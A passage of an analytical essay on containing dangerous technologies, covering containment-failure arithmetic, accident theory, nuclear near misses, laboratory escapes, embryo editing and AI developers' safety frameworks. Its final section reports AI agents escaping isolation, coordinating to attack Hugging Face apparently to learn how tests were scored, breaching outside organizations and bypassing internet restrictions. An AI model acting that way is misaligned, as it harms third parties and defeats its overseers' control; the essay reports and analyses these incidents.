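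In both cases people restricted a later step and left the underlying knowledge unrestricted, which was possible because the later step was difficult. Superintelligence might remove much of that difficulty. No laboratory can currently make a mirror genome, so an agreement not to make one needs the cooperation of a fairly small group of specialists. If an AI system could guide any competent laboratory through the work, the same agreement would have to bind thousands of people who had taken no part in discussing it.

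## Whether containment holds over time

An agreement not to make a mirror genome, or not to build nuclear weapons, protects people only while it lasts. The danger usually lasts much longer, because the knowledge of how to make them remains.

### The arithmetic of repeated exposure

If containment of a technology has a 1% chance of failing each year, independent of other years, the chance that it lasts a century without failing is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, the chance is about 90%.

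| Yearly chance of failure | No failure in 10 years | No failure in 100 years | No failure in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting the yearly risk to a tenth makes containment last about ten times as long, but any constant risk makes failure almost certain eventually. Containment can last indefinitely only if the risk keeps falling. If a yearly risk of 1% halves every 20 years, the chance that containment never fails is about 75%. In the long run, therefore, whether a technology is becoming safer matters more than how safe it is now.

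A period without disaster is weak evidence about which of these cases applies. At least two rival countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and 77 years have passed without a nuclear war. If the yearly risk of nuclear war were 1%, the chance of avoiding one for that long would be 46%. If the yearly risk were 0.1%, the chance would be 93%. The record is therefore only about twice as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one. With 95% confidence, it rules out only yearly risks above about 3.8%, and a risk that high would leave a 2% chance of avoiding nuclear war for another century.

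*A Limit to Safety* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), refers to the old example of the Thanksgiving turkey. The farmer feeds the turkey every day, and it takes each feeding as evidence that it is safe, so it has the most evidence on the day before the farmer kills it. People can judge a system's safety better than the turkey does if they study how the system works and how often it nearly fails, as well as its past record.

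### Normal accidents and reliable organizations

Sociologists have long disagreed about how safe an organization can become. Charles Perrow studied the accident at Three Mile Island and argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems. He blamed two features, which *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains. Interactive complexity means parts of a system can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means a change in one part rapidly affects others, leaving little time to correct a mistake. In a system with both features, small failures can combine and spread before anyone knows what is happening.

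Perrow thought extra safety devices might not help, because they make a system more complex. In 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as a safety feature broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. According to PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), Perrow's theory implies that a major accident in such a system becomes more likely over time, whatever people do to prevent it. He concluded that people should not build these systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

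Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers replied by studying organizations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as air traffic control and American aircraft carrier crews. They found skilled staff, stable procedures, leaders who gave safety a high priority, and a habit of learning from small mistakes. Their theory of high-reliability organizations does not assume that people are perfectly rational. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan, who describes the theory as the belief that well-designed organizations can "compensate for well-known human frailties".

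Accident records do not clearly support either theory. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out that Perrow classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. He put manufacturing at the other end of his scale, although oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow admitted that he might have judged an industry's complexity partly by how often it had accidents, which would make his argument circular.

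The examples of reliable organizations are also less convincing than they look. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into separate sectors, so their system is safe largely because it is loosely coupled. In peacetime, an aircraft carrier's crew can delay flights in bad weather. La Porte also described the people in these organizations as knowing almost everything technical about their work.

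Developers of a new technology rarely know that much. Dulac and colleagues note that the Space Shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers, which let it fly with possible problems that engineers had not fully resolved. NASA also had goals other than safety. Before the Columbia accident, managers gave Shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down to the next big launch for the International Space Station.

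Leveson and colleagues conclude that accidents depend on the design of a particular system, not on its industry. Engineers can often remove a hazard altogether, or simplify the system and loosen its coupling, instead of relying on the backup devices Perrow concentrated on. This is good advice for a chemical plant, but it is harder to follow when the dangerous feature is the reason for building the system. A missile that takes a day to launch is less likely to start a war by accident, but military leaders wanted missiles they could launch within minutes.

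### Near misses with nuclear weapons

Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the military had plenty of money, strict discipline and strong reasons to prevent an accident. According to Robertson's review of the book, Sagan examined the Cuban missile crisis, the early-warning system and the crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule, Greenland.

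During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, thinking it was a saboteur. He set off an alarm that also rang at other bases, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin a faulty connection sounded the signal for war. Pilots there were about to take off in nuclear-armed aircraft when an officer drove onto the runway and stopped them. The aircraft were there to shoot down Soviet bombers, although Robertson jokes that the bear nearly caused a nuclear strike on Cuba.

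The bomber that crashed near Thule in 1968 was carrying four hydrogen bombs while its crew monitored an early-warning radar. If the radar had gone silent, the crew could have told commanders whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it. Sagan pointed out that if the bomber had hit the radar and one of the bombs had exploded, the flight, which was meant as an extra safeguard, would have produced convincing but false evidence of an attack.

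In *Limits of safety*, a short summary of his findings, Sagan gives three reasons why there is a limit to how safe such organizations can become. Backup devices often share a hidden weakness, failures spread quickly, and people protecting their own interests do not learn enough from accidents. He expected countries with new nuclear forces to face even greater risks.

Later accidents fit this account fairly well. Sagan describes two in *On the Brink*, published in The American Scholar. In 1980 a repairman near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a socket that punctured a Titan II missile. The missile later exploded, killing one man and throwing its nine-megaton warhead about 200 yards from the silo, but the warhead did not detonate. In 2007 a bomber crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana because everyone assumed someone else had checked them.

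Another close call came in September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles.

### Success or luck

Leveson and colleagues note that people can read these events as evidence of good luck or of strong defenses. At Damascus, the warhead's last arming mechanisms stayed inactive, as its designers intended. The accident also helped persuade officials to adopt solid fuel, less sensitive explosives and better safety devices. At Volk Field, the outcome depended on one officer reaching the runway in time.

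The two readings differ mainly over how likely each near miss was to end in disaster. Suppose there had been twenty serious ones. If each had a 10% chance of causing a nuclear explosion or a war, the chance of surviving all twenty would be about 12%. If each had a 1% chance, it would be about 82%. Our survival is therefore evidence against the 10% figure. But even at 1% each, twenty near misses in 77 years amount to a yearly risk of about 0.26%, or roughly a one in four chance of disaster in a century.

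Sagan concluded, as quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, that the military had done worse than people knew but better than they should have expected. That seems fair, because safety devices clearly prevented some accidents, but several crises each depended on the judgment of one person who could easily have decided differently.

### How many countries have the bomb

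Nuclear weapons have spread to new countries much more slowly than people feared. In an October 1960 debate reproduced by the Carnegie Endowment (2003), John F. Kennedy cited indications that 10, 15 or 20 countries would be able to make nuclear weapons by the end of 1964. Five had tested one by then. In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, unless negotiations succeeded. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

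Kennedy was warning about what might happen without agreements, so the low number of nuclear-armed states does not show that he was wrong. It is better evidence of successful containment than the absence of nuclear war is. Dozens of countries could have tried to build a bomb, and many considered it or started work before giving up. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory. Restraint also had identifiable causes, including the scarcity of fissile material, inspections, American security guarantees and pressure from larger countries.

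Luck still played some part, since if a few large countries had decided differently, their neighbors might have followed. Governments have also used force where agreements seemed to be failing. For example, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Such an attack may delay a program but also convince its leaders that they need a bomb.

Limits on the largest arsenals have lasted less well. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian long-range weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. It expired in February 2026 without a successor. The world still has only about 12,000 warheads, down from a peak of around 70,000 in the 1980s, but China has been adding to its stockpile. With three large arsenals, each government has to plan for two possible opponents, which makes a new limit harder to negotiate.

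### Escapes from laboratories

Laboratories have let dangerous organisms out more often than armies have lost control of nuclear weapons. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham's medical school in England, caught the disease and died. The last known natural case had occurred in Somalia the year before. Investigators never established exactly how the virus reached her. Doctors isolated and vaccinated people who had been near her, and her mother was the only other person who caught it.

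In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff had removed a clogged exhaust filter without replacing it. The Soviet death count was 66, while witnesses put the number at about 105. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident thirteen years later. The death toll was limited mainly because anthrax does not normally spread from person to person.

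An influenza virus that appeared in China and the Soviet Union in 1977 spread around the world and infected millions of people. It closely matched strains from 1949 and 1950. Influenza changes constantly in nature, so the virus had probably spent the years in between in a freezer. Dhawan and colleagues attribute the outbreak to laboratory work, possibly on a vaccine. They suggest that researchers might have thawed an old strain in response to American alarm over a 1976 swine flu outbreak that never became an epidemic. There is little direct evidence for that, but if it is true, work meant to protect people from influenza led to the 1977 pandemic.

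Both sides in the dispute over altered influenza viruses relied on records of laboratory accidents, and the records are poor. Three attempts to count accidents worldwide show how much depends on the method:

- Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, found 71 incidents involving especially dangerous pathogens, including some deliberate attacks. An earlier search of medical papers had found only three of them.
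- Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, found 309 infections, eight deaths and 16 escapes. More than two-thirds of the infections came from mistakes in procedure.
- Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, extended the period by three years, to 2024, and found 712 infections. Three more years can hardly explain such a large increase, so much of it probably comes from a wider search.

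Manheim and Lewis explain that so many accidents stay hidden because workers expect blame, laboratories may lose funding, and governments want to protect their reputations. The published lists also contain errors. Manheim and Lewis's table, for example, classes smallpox as a bacterium and seems to list one outbreak among cattle twice.

Canadian data give a rough idea of what is missing, because licensed laboratories there must report exposures. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* counted 71 confirmed incidents that year, or about one for every 15 licenses. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* reports that incidents between 2016 and 2024 affected 1,058 people, 96.6% of whom did not become infected. The other 36 or so, about four a year, were or may have been infected. Blacksell and colleagues found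 only three infections in Canada in 22 years. The mandatory system therefore recorded about 30 times as many per year, although some of the additional cases may have been mild or uncertain.

Most of these accidents harm nobody outside the laboratory, but a few are very large. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant and released *Brucella*, a bacterium that usually infects livestock. Blacksell and colleagues report that 10,528 people became infected. The average accident is a poor guide to the worst one, and the chance of a very bad accident grows with the number of laboratories.

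### A treaty without inspectors

The Sverdlovsk plant was part of a Soviet weapons program that violated the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty, in force since 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and then expanded its program in secret, eventually employing tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large the program was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989.

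Joy cited the American decision to renounce biological weapons as a precedent. That decision was a real sacrifice, but the Soviet response shows that one country's restraint does not guarantee another's. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Inspections would be difficult, and harder than tracking uranium, because a vaccine factory and a weapons plant can use much of the same equipment.

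The convention has probably still done some good. No government openly claims a right to biological weapons, and countries that want them have to work in secret, which is slower and more expensive. That helps against weapons that military leaders never much liked, but it would be far too weak a barrier against an organism that could cause an existential catastrophe, because a single secret program could create such an organism.

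### Restraint over edited embryos

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the resulting child and their descendants inherit the change. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, partly because the method was unproven and there were already safe ways to prevent infection. A third child was born the following year, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

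Nobody has publicly confirmed another such birth since. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues reviewed the policies of 96 countries and found that 75 prohibited the practice, though five of those allowed for possible exceptions. The United States has no outright ban, but since 2015 Congress has used its budget laws to stop regulators from considering applications for trials.

Restraint on embryo editing has lasted partly because few people need the technology. Most couples who might pass on a serious genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. Companies may now create more demand. In 2025 several start-ups, including Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced research on embryo editing, and Preventive raised about $30 million. Its founder said the company would not go ahead unless the method proved safe. That May, three professional organizations for cell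 and gene therapy had called for a ten-year moratorium.

This case offers only modest encouragement about more dangerous technologies. The 2018 breach affected three children and their possible descendants, so society could punish the scientist, tighten the rules and carry on. It also came to light largely because He Jiankui wanted recognition for his work, and a laboratory that wanted to keep such a birth secret might well succeed.

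### Promises by AI developers

AI companies have promised to contain their systems mainly through safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities a model might develop, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will adopt if it does. Anthropic published one in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. Each company writes its own framework, largely judges its own compliance, and can change the rules.

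In its first framework, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities. In February 2026 the company replaced the framework with a version that dropped this unconditional promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

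A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may leave the most powerful AI to less careful ones. But companies are most tempted to take risks in a close race, so the new condition removes the promise when people would need it most. The original promise lasted less than two and a half years.

### AI systems that reached outside their tests

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how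 the test was scored.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during badly configured tests, as the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The incidents dated back to April, and the company disclosed a fourth in September.

These events resemble the accidents Perrow described. The agents interacted in ways their developers had not planned, and they acted before people noticed. A safeguard that relies on one agent to watch another may also fail if both have the same weakness, as with the backup devices Sagan studied. But the harm was limited, and the companies published what had happened, as theorists of high-reliability organizations recommend.

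Both companies then slowed down. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. Anthropic stopped outside tests of hacking ability and suspended some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

The pauses did not prevent another failure on September 20, when an OpenAI agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that the company stopped that training run and then paused most other work that let its most capable models use tools. Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it in internal tests.

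Supporters of gradual adaptation can fairly point out that small failures came before any large one, and that companies gave up time and money in response. In Suleyman's terms, OpenAI showed that it could curtail its technology, at least while the models ran on its own computers. It was much worse at monitoring them, taking about a week to recognize its own agents' attack. Anthropic's earliest breach went undisclosed for more than three months.

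The companies also decided when to stop and will mostly decide when to start again. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, but a company that loses money every week it waits has a strong financial incentive to decide that its safeguards are good enough. Six companies signed a White House accord on September 29 that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so an auditor who thought a company was restarting too soon could object but would have no legal power under it to keep the models switched off.
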